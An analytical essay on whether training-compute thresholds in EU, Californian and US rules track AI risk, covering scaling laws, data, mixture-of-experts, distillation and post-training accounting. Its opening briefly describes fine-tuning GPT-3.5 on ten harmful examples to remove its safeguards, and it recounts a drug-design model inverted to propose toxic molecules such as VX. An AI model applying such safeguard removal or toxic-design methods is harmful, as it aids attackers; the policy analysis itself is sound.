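Adding or removing safeguards can change how dangerous a model is with hardly any effect on its training compute. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on only 10 harmful examples, after which it complied with nearly any harmful instruction. This cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's public service and added a negligible amount to the model's training compute. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune it in this way, and the developer cannot withdraw the model.

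A model's danger also depends on how many people use it. If one user in ten million wanted to commit a serious attack (an invented rate), a model with a thousand users would almost certainly have no such users, while a model with a billion would have about a hundred. Monitoring might catch some of them. The Commission can consider reach when it designates a model, but the 10^25 presumption doesn't take it into account.

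How much danger an ability adds depends on society's existing defences. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that each kind of misuse should be assessed by its marginal risk, which is how much more harm people could do with the model than with search engines and other existing tools, given those defences. A model can therefore score higher than its predecessor on a test of dangerous knowledge without adding much danger, if a lack of knowledge was never what held attackers back. The paper reviewed studies of misuse and found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk of openly released models.

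Ability still matters. A model that cannot find software flaws will not help anyone exploit them, regardless of its safeguards or how many people use it. Greater ability raises the possible harm, and the other factors influence how much of it happens. Premise 4 is therefore reasonable as a claim about the worst case, but it is a weak way to rank actual models by danger.

### A molecule generator and a chatbot

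Comparing a small specialised model with a large general one tests both premises. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals developed MegaSyn to design molecules that might become drugs. The program normally penalises candidates it predicts will be toxic. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) reversed this penalty as a thought experiment for a conference on chemical and biological weapons, and described the result in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. In less than six hours on the company's own server, the program generated 40,000 molecules that met their cut-off, including the nerve agent VX.

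The paper doesn't report how many operations training took. Even a server with eight A100 processors running at full rated speed for a month would perform only about 6.5 × 10^21, and training the 405-billion-parameter Llama model took almost 6,000 times as many. Yet the small model is probably more worrying for proposing new toxic molecules. Comparing the two models' losses would not show this either, since a loss on chemical structures and a loss on web text measure different things.

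The large model may still be more dangerous overall. Urbina and colleagues made none of the molecules, and making them would take a method of synthesis, the ingredients and the skill to handle them safely. A general model could be more useful to a beginner at those later stages, and it could also help with fraud or cyberattacks, which MegaSyn cannot. Ranking the two models by compute therefore gives the right order for breadth of ability, but probably the wrong order for designing toxic molecules. Which model adds more danger depends on which steps a would-be attacker needs help with, so we can't tell from compute alone.

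The existing rules cover only one of the pair. The EU and Californian rules leave out MegaSyn because it is not a general-purpose model, and the biological threshold in Biden's order would not have covered it either, because it was trained on chemical structures.

### Hooker's objection and the reply

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues that policymakers who choose a number such as 10^25 or 10^26 are assuming that risk changes in some important way around that amount of compute, even though the relation between the two is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Researchers also have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. She objects, too, that the rules are vague about which risks they are meant to reduce. At the time, almost no released model exceeded the thresholds, so they did nothing about harms from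 models already in use. Hooker concludes that the thresholds as written would probably fail to reduce risk, but suggests improvements for governments that keep them.

Later events partly support this. Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 scaling study with Kaplan and now also works at Anthropic, said in December 2026 that compute tracks the frontier of ability less well than outsiders expect. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports him saying that relying on 10^26 FLOPs alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules. He did not conclude that regulators should abandon compute, and Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOPs.

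The usual reply to Hooker, a point Heim and Koessler also make, is that compute is the only measure available before training. Benchmarks require a trained model, and users can't be counted until release.

The reply is largely right, except that developers can forecast a planned model's loss, and sometimes its benchmark scores, from small runs of their own, as OpenAI and Meta did. Such a forecast uses the developer's own data and methods, so it should be more informative than a count of operations. But outsiders would find it hard to check, and it would have the same weakness with post-training that Kaplan found in loss.

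The reply also shows only why a government might use compute for duties that begin before training. Many duties concern the release of a finished model, and by then evaluators can test it directly for dangerous abilities. The lack of an alternative does not make compute a better predictor of danger, and counting compute early would be useless if the two were unrelated.

In Owen's results, predictions are off by an average of 18 points for a single task, and typically by 6 points for an average over many tasks. Suppose a regulator would be concerned about a model that solves half the problems in a test of cyberattack skills, and the trend from smaller models predicts that the next one will solve 35%. With an 18-point error, the model could actually solve 53%. If the 35% were instead a prediction for an average over many tasks, a 6-point error would still leave the model below half, at 41%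 at most. A regulator using a compute threshold could therefore predict a model's general ability with some confidence, but could say little about its skill at cyberattacks.

A model above a compute threshold will probably be more capable across the board than a much smaller one built at the same time with similar methods. That is a fair reason to require tests for dangerous abilities, but it does little to justify treating the model as dangerous before anyone has tested it. Officials also cannot infer that a model below the threshold is safe. It may have a particular dangerous ability, as MegaSyn did, or may have gained one after pre-training, which is when o3 gained much of its skill.

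## How data, architecture and better methods change what a FLOP buys

Premise 5 is that a given number of operations produces about the same ability for every developer, whatever the data, architecture, training methods and year. The two scaling papers do not support it, because each fitted its main curve to one type of model and one collection of text. The curves show how much extra operations improve a model within one setup, but they are little help in comparing two setups.

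### What the constants depend on

In the Chinchilla equation, the floor E depends on the text and on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. If one model's tokenizer cuts a passage into 250 tokens and another's cuts it into 200, the two models predict the passage equally well when they give the whole of it the same probability. But if the first model has a loss of 2.0 per token, the second has a loss of 2.5, because the same total loss of 500 is spread over fewer tokens.

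The exponent relating loss to compute also varies between studies. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small transformers for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and found that the loss above the floor falls with compute at an exponent of 0.093. Porian and colleagues had found 0.092 to 0.106 with the same tokenizer and slightly different data. Chinchilla's exponent is 0.154, with a different tokenizer and different data. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 90 times the compute at 0.154 and about 1,700 times at 0.093. Some of the difference in exponents may come from the size of the runs, because the largest transformer Gundlach and colleagues trained had only 29 million parameters. Whatever the cause, nobody can tell from a count of operations which curve a developer is on.

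### Better text and repeated text

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of how much data matters. Patel and Han took published model recipes and public text collections typical of their time, from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations with up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text had the same effect as using 12 times the compute, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one had the same effect as using 3.7 times the compute. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The 2025 collection drew on far more of the web, and its curators filtered it with a program trained to predict which text improves a model.

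Patel and Han found that The Pile, a collection from 22 sources that include medical papers, program code and patents, did much worse than the older Reddit-linked pages. They suspect that little of this material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The order might well be reversed on a test about patents. There is probably no single exchange rate between better text and more compute, because the rate depends on which ability one measures.

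The gains from better data may also shrink as models grow. Patel and Han argue that a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one can absorb almost anything. Consistent with this, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that finishing an 8-billion-parameter model's training on practice problems for two mathematics tests raised its scores by 24.0% and 6.4%, but the improvement was negligible for the 405-billion-parameter model. Still, data quality matters well above 10^19 operations. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison by Li and colleagues at 10^20 to 10^22 operations that found a tenfold gain in efficiency from one carefully filtered collection, though most older web collections were within a factor of three of each other.

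Heavy filtering leaves less text, so the developer has to repeat it. In the European Commission's example, a model with 2.6 billion parameters was trained on 164 passes through 61 billion tokens, which took 1.5 × 10^23 operations. A single pass would have taken 9.5 × 10^20. The published Chinchilla constants give a loss of 2.04 if the later passes were as useful as new text, and 2.34 if they were useless. The actual loss is probably between the two, though it could be even higher if the model memorised its text. It can't be estimated from the Chinchilla experiments, because they used no repetition. According to Patel and Han, dozens of passes through the best text give worse results than training on a larger collection of lower average quality.

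### Small models trained for a long time

For a given amount of training compute, better text produces a more capable model. Overtraining, which means using far more text than is compute-optimal for a model's size, produces a less capable one.

*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, estimates that training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens took 7.2 × 10^23 operations. That is 22% more than Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10^23, though the Llama model is about a ninth of Chinchilla's size. It was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

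| | Chinchilla | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Training compute | 5.9 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Predicted loss, published constants | 1.94 | 1.95 |
| Predicted loss, corrected constants | 1.98 | 2.02 |
| Operations to process one token in use | 140 billion | 16 billion |

The Chinchilla formula predicts that the smaller model will be slightly worse despite being trained with more compute. A model of the best size could reach the same loss with about half of the 7.2 × 10^23 operations according to the formula's published constants, or less than a fifth according to the corrected ones. Both figures are extrapolations, since the Chinchilla experiments used fewer than roughly 100 tokens per parameter, as *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) points out.

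The bottom row shows why a developer would do this. Once the finished models have processed about a trillion tokens, the smaller one has saved enough computation to offset its extra training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for the lowest loss at a fixed training budget, and that few companies have that goal. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* considers a developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens in use. The best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text. For the same quality, this cuts total computation by 28% but raises training compute by about 29%. A company just below a threshold could therefore cross it just by training a smaller model that takes less computation to run.

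Meta reports that its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 69.4% on the 57-subject test where the larger Chinchilla scored 67.6%. The comparison is not clean, because Meta's figure is for a version with additional training after pre-training, and the training text was two years newer. But premise 5 assumes there are no such differences. Overtraining should have made Llama 3 slightly worse than Chinchilla, so something else more than made up for it.

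Overtraining has since become common. The Llama 3 team deliberately trained its smaller models well past the compute-optimal point, and Patel and Han estimate that frontier models are trained at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio of text to parameters.

### Mixture-of-experts models and the case of DeepSeek-V3

The 6ND shortcut assumes that every parameter is used to process every token, but a mixture-of-experts model leaves most of its parameters unused for any given token. Each layer of an ordinary transformer has a block that processes all tokens. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that block with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few that score highest.

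DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 61 layers, and all but the first three contain experts. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each of those layers has one expert that handles every token and 256 others, of which the router chooses eight. The model has 671 billion parameters in total, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The shortcut gives very different answers depending on which parameters go into it:

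- Active parameters: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations
- All parameters: 6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 operations

The model is at a third of the EU threshold if only active parameters are counted, and at six times the threshold if all parameters are. The first count is right because the computer performs no operations for experts the router doesn't select. *UberWeb* uses active parameters for the same reason. The European Commission's general method multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which also leaves out idle experts.

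The hardware record confirms this. Pre-training took 2.664 million hours of work by H800 processors, the version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. The Commission's examples put the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the processors could have performed at most 9.5 × 10^24 operations. The active count implies that they ran at about 35% of their rated speed, which is ordinary, while the full count implies more than six times their rated speed. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which these chips handle about twice as fast, but the full count would still be three times what they could have performed.

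DeepSeek compared the pre-trained model with Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which is dense. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a ninth of Llama's compute and did better on most tests:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Position relative to 10^25 | Below | Above |
| 57-subject test | 87.1 | 84.4 |
| Harder version of that test | 64.4 | 52.8 |
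| Competition mathematics | 61.6 | 49.0 |
| Writing short programs | 65.2 | 54.9 |
| Reading comprehension, harder set | 51.3 | 56.8 |
| Loss on mixed text (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.548 | 0.542 |

DeepSeek ran all these tests itself, with the same settings for both models. The result is awkward for a threshold at 10^25, because the law's presumption of high-impact capabilities covers only the weaker model. It is also awkward for premise 3, because Llama is far behind in mathematics despite being very slightly ahead on bits per byte, a form of loss that does not depend on the tokenizer.

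It is unclear how much of this comes from the architecture. Gundlach and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies, credit mixture-of-experts designs with about a twofold gain in efficiency. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports a gain of more than sevenfold, because a model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.8 billion are active, matched a dense model with 6.1 billion. Even a sevenfold gain is smaller than the gap between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama. DeepSeek had also raised the share of mathematics and program code in its training text, which would explain why its lead is largest on those subjects. Meta had chosen a plain dense design because it was more stable to train.

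Mixture-of-experts models also need their own scaling laws. *Towards Greater Leverage* finds that, for a fixed budget, they do best with fewer parameters and more text than dense models. The Chinchilla ratio is not well defined for them. DeepSeek-V3 has 22 tokens per parameter counting all its parameters, which looks almost exactly compute-optimal, but 400 counting only the active ones, which looks heavily overtrained. Researchers have proposed formulas with separate terms for active parameters and the number of experts. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) presents a theory in which adding experts mainly changes the constants, not the exponents. If that is right, the advantage over dense models is a roughly fixed multiple of compute at every scale, including 10^25 FLOP. Some earlier work found that the advantage fades as models grow, but *Towards Greater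 Leverage* disputes this.

### Learning from a larger model

There are two main ways to distil a larger model, the teacher, into a smaller one, the student. The student can learn to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Ordinary text shows only the token that actually came next, while these probabilities also show how likely the alternatives were, so they give the student more information. Alternatively, the teacher can write text, such as worked solutions to problems, and the student trains on it in the usual way.

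Both methods can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example described in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after further training on machine-written problems. That training added about 2% to the model's compute. DeepSeek also used distillation, taking examples of long reasoning from its R1 model for the final stage of V3's training. That stage took 5,000 of the 2.788 million processor-hours used to train V3.

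A student's compute is therefore a poor guide to its ability unless one also knows its teacher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study of how ability depends on training compute, excludes distilled models from its data for this reason. A regulator cannot exclude them, because they are on the market alongside other models.

Distillation has limits. Erben and colleagues note that small models with high scores on one test seem to lack the larger models' flexibility across subjects. Someone must also train the teacher model first, so a threshold that covers the teacher gives the authorities some warning of what its students may be able to do. This warning is less useful if different companies in different countries develop the teacher and the student.

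### How fast methods improve

Two models trained in the same month can differ in all these ways. The average performance achieved with a given amount of compute also rises over time, as developers adopt better data and methods. Researchers call this improvement algorithmic efficiency, although much of it comes from data. They measure it by how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance falls.

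Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known sizes, amounts of training text and losses on standard collections of text. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla equation in which the value of each parameter and each token grows at a constant yearly rate. By this fit, the compute needed for a given loss halves about every 8 months, so methods become about 2.8 times as efficient each year. The 95% interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly efficiency gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times. Training compute grew so fast over the same period that it contributed more to the improvement than better methods did.

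The estimate depends on assuming that efficiency grows steadily and that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Anson Ho, the first author, called the second assumption "clearly false" in his 2026 review for Epoch AI. He also describes Parker Whitfill's criticism that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one.

Later estimates, made in quite different ways, are spread over a wide range:

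- Patel and Han's experiments imply a gain of 1.57 times a year from text and recipes together. They call their study extremely small in scale and list several kinds of improvement that it could not detect.
- Gundlach and colleagues tested innovations one by one, added estimates from other studies, and arrived at about 2.1 times a year for 2012 to 2023.
- *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives about 3.5 times, based on how the length of the tasks that models can complete grows with their training compute.
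- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts many tests on one scale and gets between 4 and 8 times, depending on the definition of progress and on which family of Llama models supplies the relation between compute and score. Its widest interval runs from 1, meaning no progress at all, to 10.
- Ho's best guess in the 2026 review is about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Unlike the others, this is meant to include post-training.
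- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at models that reached a level of ability with less compute than any before them. The median rate is 16 times a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement is about 60.

The highest estimates of yearly efficiency gains partly reflect differences between developers as well as progress over time. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, and DeepSeek-V3 followed five months later with less than a ninth of the compute. Treated as a trend, that difference would imply a gain of about 350 times a year. But Meta could have built a mixture-of-experts model in July and chose not to. A method that selects the model trained with the least compute at each level of ability will count some of these differences as progress.

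### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important improvement, the change from LSTMs to transformers, was worth more in larger runs, whereas most estimates assume that an improvement is worth the same multiple at every size. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to bring the loss to 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to bring it to 2.5 above the floor. Most later changes to the transformer were worth the same small multiple at every size, and their combined gain was less than the product of their separate effects.

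Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the total gain since 2012 is about 3,360-fold. This is the product of three factors: 352 from the change to transformers, 3.7 from better division of the budget between model size and text, and 2.6 from improvements that don't depend on scale. For very small runs, the total gain is less than a hundredfold. The 3,360-fold figure relies on a long extrapolation. Ho points out that the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 operations and calls projecting such results to 10^23 heroic.

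If the finding holds, much of the measured progress came from developers moving to larger runs, where the transformer's advantage is greater. But the EU's threshold stays at 10^25, and developers already used transformers when the EU chose it, so that part of the gain will not come again. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar calculation for runs fixed at 10^18 operations, where efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 8. Almost all of that gain comes from the single change to transformers. This is a reason to favour the lower estimates of the yearly rate for a threshold set in 2023.

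There are also reasons to favour the higher estimates. Better data seems to have mattered more than better algorithms in recent years, as Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, and the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of better data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also raises the possibility that methods improve faster at 10^25 operations than at 10^21, but it had too few models to check.

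### What 10^25 operations cover after three years

EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, after three years 10^25 operations will achieve what would have taken g³ times as many at the start, and an ability that once took 10^25 operations will take 10^25 divided by g³.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What 10^25 operations are worth after three years, in starting-year operations | Operations then needed for ability that took 10^25 |
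|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 9.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.83 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 10^28 | 10^22 |

At the lowest rate, a company could now match a 2023 model trained with 10^25 operations using just over a quarter of the threshold amount. At the tenfold rate, it would need only a thousandth. Based on the 2023 white paper's estimate of about $100 million for 10^26 operations, the training would cost $2.6 million in the first case and $10,000 in the second. The table omits the 60-fold rate because over three years it gives the absurd result that a single A100 processor could do the training in less than two days.

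The true figure is probably between the first and third rows for pre-training alone, and higher with post-training included. As a rough check, Ho compares GPT-3, from 2020, with OpenAI's much later gpt-oss-20b, which used the same amount of training compute and does substantially better on the 57-subject test. The difference works out at 2 to 5 times a year.

Even the lowest row makes it hard to treat 10^25 operations as a constant level of danger. Under the middle estimate from Ho and colleagues, an ability that took 10^26 operations (the American threshold) in 2023 would now take 4.4 × 10^24, less than half the European threshold of 10^25.

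### Do developers spend the gains on larger runs?

Defenders of thresholds can reasonably reply that leading developers use efficiency gains to build better models with as much compute as they can afford, rather than to train the same model more cheaply, so the most advanced models stay above the threshold. Erben and colleagues describe this as the industry trend, and it is supported by the four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute for notable models from 2018 to 2024. If the aim is to catch the most advanced models, it hardly matters that 10^25 operations can now train a more capable model than before.

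The evidence since then is mixed. According to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Its title adds that GPT-6 "probably won't" repeat this. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing for its size, but argues that the race to scale up pre-training is not over. In February 2026, Ho wrote that abilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. And according to the IT之家 report on Sam McCandlish's remarks in December 2026, most of the Claude models Anthropic trained in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations. They may all be above the EU threshold, but a frontier developer that used every efficiency gain to train larger models would have passed 10^26 by now.

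Spending on compute has not slowed. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that it was growing by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI. These totals cover research experiments and answering users' questions as well as training, so they show that the companies want more computation but not that any single training run is getting larger. The reply still describes the industry fairly well over several years, but it is unreliable for a particular model, and less reliable for a threshold at 10^26 than for one at 10^25.

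It also applies only to the leaders. A company two years behind them gets most of the same improvements, since researchers publish many of their methods and anyone can copy them. It may also stop at whatever level of ability its customers need. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was under the EU threshold, but DeepSeek found its chat version comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading models of the time. If efficiency gains grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, the smallest developers will benefit less than these averages imply. But Patel and Han measured their twelvefold gain from better text at 10^19 operations, a millionth of the EU threshold, so at least that part of the progress is available to developers with very little compute.

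## Which computation the thresholds count

Premise 6 is that training compute is the compute that matters. In the scaling papers, C is the number of operations in a single pre-training run. Developers now also use a lot of computation for training after pre-training, for producing training data with other models, and for letting a finished model reason at length before it answers. The legal totals include only some of this computation.

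Biden's executive order referred only to the "computing power" used to train a model, while SB 53 also includes computing power used for modifications after the original training run. Article 51 of the AI Act refers to "cumulative" computation. Recital 111, which the European Commission quotes in its guidelines, extends this to methods meant to make a model more capable before release, including the generation of synthetic data. None of these texts includes the computation a finished model performs for its users.

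At first, it made little difference whether a threshold counted post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, so including post-training raised the total by about 1%.

### Learning from the model's own answers

Pre-training uses text that already exists. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers to problems, and the training program makes the successful ones more probable. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, started from DeepSeek-V3, the mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* describes the main loop:

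1. The training program picks a batch of questions.
2. The model writes several answers to each question, including its reasoning.
3. The program scores the answers, for example by comparing the final result with the known solution or by running the model's code.
4. It compares each score with the average for the same question.
5. It adjusts the parameters to make the better answers more probable, while limiting how far the model can drift, and starts again with new questions.

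Reasoning models learn during reinforcement learning to write long chains of working before they answer. Each extra token takes about two operations per active parameter. A reasoning model therefore uses additional compute once during this training and again each time somebody asks it a question.

OpenAI showed both effects when it announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reproduces the two charts, which show that o1's score on a difficult mathematics test rose with more reinforcement learning and also with more computation per problem. Neither quantity appears in the Chinchilla formula.

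### What post-training costs and what it buys

Erben and colleagues, in their JRC study, put post-training at approximately 20% of R1's compute. The figure comes from Epoch AI, which had to infer some of the inputs. It assumed 8,000 training steps, with 1,024 questions per step, 64 answers per question and 4,000 tokens per answer, or about 2 trillion tokens in all. At 8 operations per active parameter per token, the total is about 6.1 × 10^23 operations, against roughly 3 × 10^24 for pre-training. (The usual figure is 6 operations. It is higher here because V3's way of relating tokens to each other is unusually expensive.)

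The number of questions per step was a guess, and halving it would halve the result. The estimate also covers only the first of two rounds of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek has since disclosed that all of R1's additional training took 147,000 processor-hours, about 5% of the 2.788 million it had spent on V3. Performing 6.1 × 10^23 operations in the first round's 101,000 hours would have required the chips to run at about 85% of their rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic, far above what large training runs achieve. The 20% figure is therefore probably several times too high.

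A lower figure would mean that even less computation produced R1's gains over V3. In DeepSeek's own tests, this small addition to the operation count roughly doubled the score on a competition mathematics exam, from 39.2% for V3 to 79.8% for R1, but raised the score on the 57-subject test only from 88.5 to 90.8. R1 also performed about as well as o1 on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported for both models. Yet even with Epoch AI's high estimate for both rounds, R1's total is about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU threshold.

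OpenAI's models show the same effect at larger scale, though outsiders have to estimate the compute. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o as their base model. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search, even though it very likely took less compute to train. Epoch roughly estimates that the new reasoning methods let a developer cut pre-training tenfold without losing performance.

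That saving could move a model from above the EU threshold to below it. Suppose a developer had planned 2 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 2 × 10^23 of post-training. With the new methods, the developer would need only 2 × 10^24 of pre-training and the same 2 × 10^23 of post-training. The total would fall from 2.02 × 10^25, about twice the threshold, to 2.2 × 10^24, less than a quarter of it. Epoch AI cautions that the tenfold saving rests on limited data and varies from test to test.

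GPT-5's total was lower because OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less compute, not because pre-training had stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5, with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, scored at least as well as the trend predicted. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI kept GPT-5 small because post-training a larger model would have required more time, experiments and data than OpenAI had. Epoch AI expected the reduction in compute to be temporary because, by one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months and at that rate would soon make up much of the total.

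For at least one recent model, training done on top of the base model already accounts for most of the total compute. The software company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute in the final model came from the base (quoted in Digital Applied, 2026). Moonshot describes the rest as "continued pretraining & high-compute RL training" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Cursor has not said how much of its three quarters went to each.

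### Counting by default

Erben and colleagues wanted a definition of cumulative compute that would still work after changes of this kind. Their rule counts all computation that directly contributes to updating the released model's parameters, unless there is a clear reason to exclude it. In doubtful cases, computation counts if it updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state.

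They test the rule on AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which learned by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while learning from that move took about 10^11. Counting only the parameter updates would miss more than 99% of the operations. The JRC rule also counts the search, because the practice positions depended on the program's current skill and would be much less useful to a different program. The same reasoning applies to the answers R1 generated during reinforcement learning.

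Computation by auxiliary models is harder to count. The Allen Institute for AI trained its 405-billion-parameter Tülu model on pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer the better one. Several models wrote the answers, and another graded them. Erben and colleagues count Tülu's own training on these pairs and the calculations by a fixed reference copy of it. The total is about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/80,000 of the original training. They leave out the models that wrote and graded the answers, because other developers could reuse that text. Including those models' training would also require deciding how much of it to assign to Tülu, and nobody knows how to do that.

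By the same logic, they exclude the computation used to generate reusable synthetic data, though they concede that recital 111 explicitly includes it. For merged models, which combine the parameters of several versions, they count the training of a shared base once and add the separate training of each version. But if a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into one mixture-of-experts model, they would count only the largest model's training, which gives 10^25 operations instead of 10^26. They acknowledge that a developer could use this rule to hide operations.

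The study also proposes that providers need not track in detail operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. This is reasonable for accuracy, since two standard ways of estimating the same run often differ by more than that, but less reasonable as a guide to a model's ability. Even by Epoch AI's high estimate, R1's first round of reinforcement learning was about 16% of the total, so a provider could have left it out of detailed tracking. Erben and colleagues recognise the problem and would let regulators demand figures for any technique that worries them.

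### The Commission's rules

The European Commission took a broader approach in its July 2025 guidelines. For the 10^25 threshold, providers should generally include all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even samples the developer discards. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. For the lower threshold of 10^23, only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates counts, so the two EU thresholds apply to different quantities.

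| Computation | C in the scaling papers | Erben and colleagues | European Commission, for 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Left out | Counted | Counted |
| Writing private synthetic data | Left out | Left out if reusable | Counted |
| Writing public synthetic data | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Training a separate reward model | Left out | Usually left out | Left out |
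| Existing models built into a mixture of experts | Left out | Largest one only | All of them |
| Failed experiments | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Answering users | Left out | Left out | Left out |

Whether synthetic data is public or private can decide a model's legal status. Suppose a developer uses a model with 400 billion active parameters to generate 10 trillion tokens and keeps the best trillion. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 8 × 10^24 operations. The developer then trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the trillion it kept, which takes another 6 × 10^24. The EU total is 1.4 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. If the synthetic text is publicly accessible, the EU total for the same model is 6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic text because a developer who collects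 public text may be unable to tell which parts of it a machine wrote. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, so the Californian total could be 6 × 10^24 in both cases.

Excluding failed experiments also leaves out a large amount of computation. Epoch AI found in 2026 that final training runs made up a minority of research and development compute at all three companies it compared, including the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai. Leaving experiments out makes sense because a developer can use the knowledge they produce in many models, but that knowledge is also one reason two final runs of the same size can produce very different models.

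### One third of the original

Companies often modify models that someone else has trained. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations, the criterion is 10^25, and a company that adds 8 × 10^24 stays below it. If the company doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the criterion is instead a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for models in the systemic-risk class, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. Adding 8 × 10^24 to a model in the systemic-risk class would then make the company a provider with its own systemic-risk duties.

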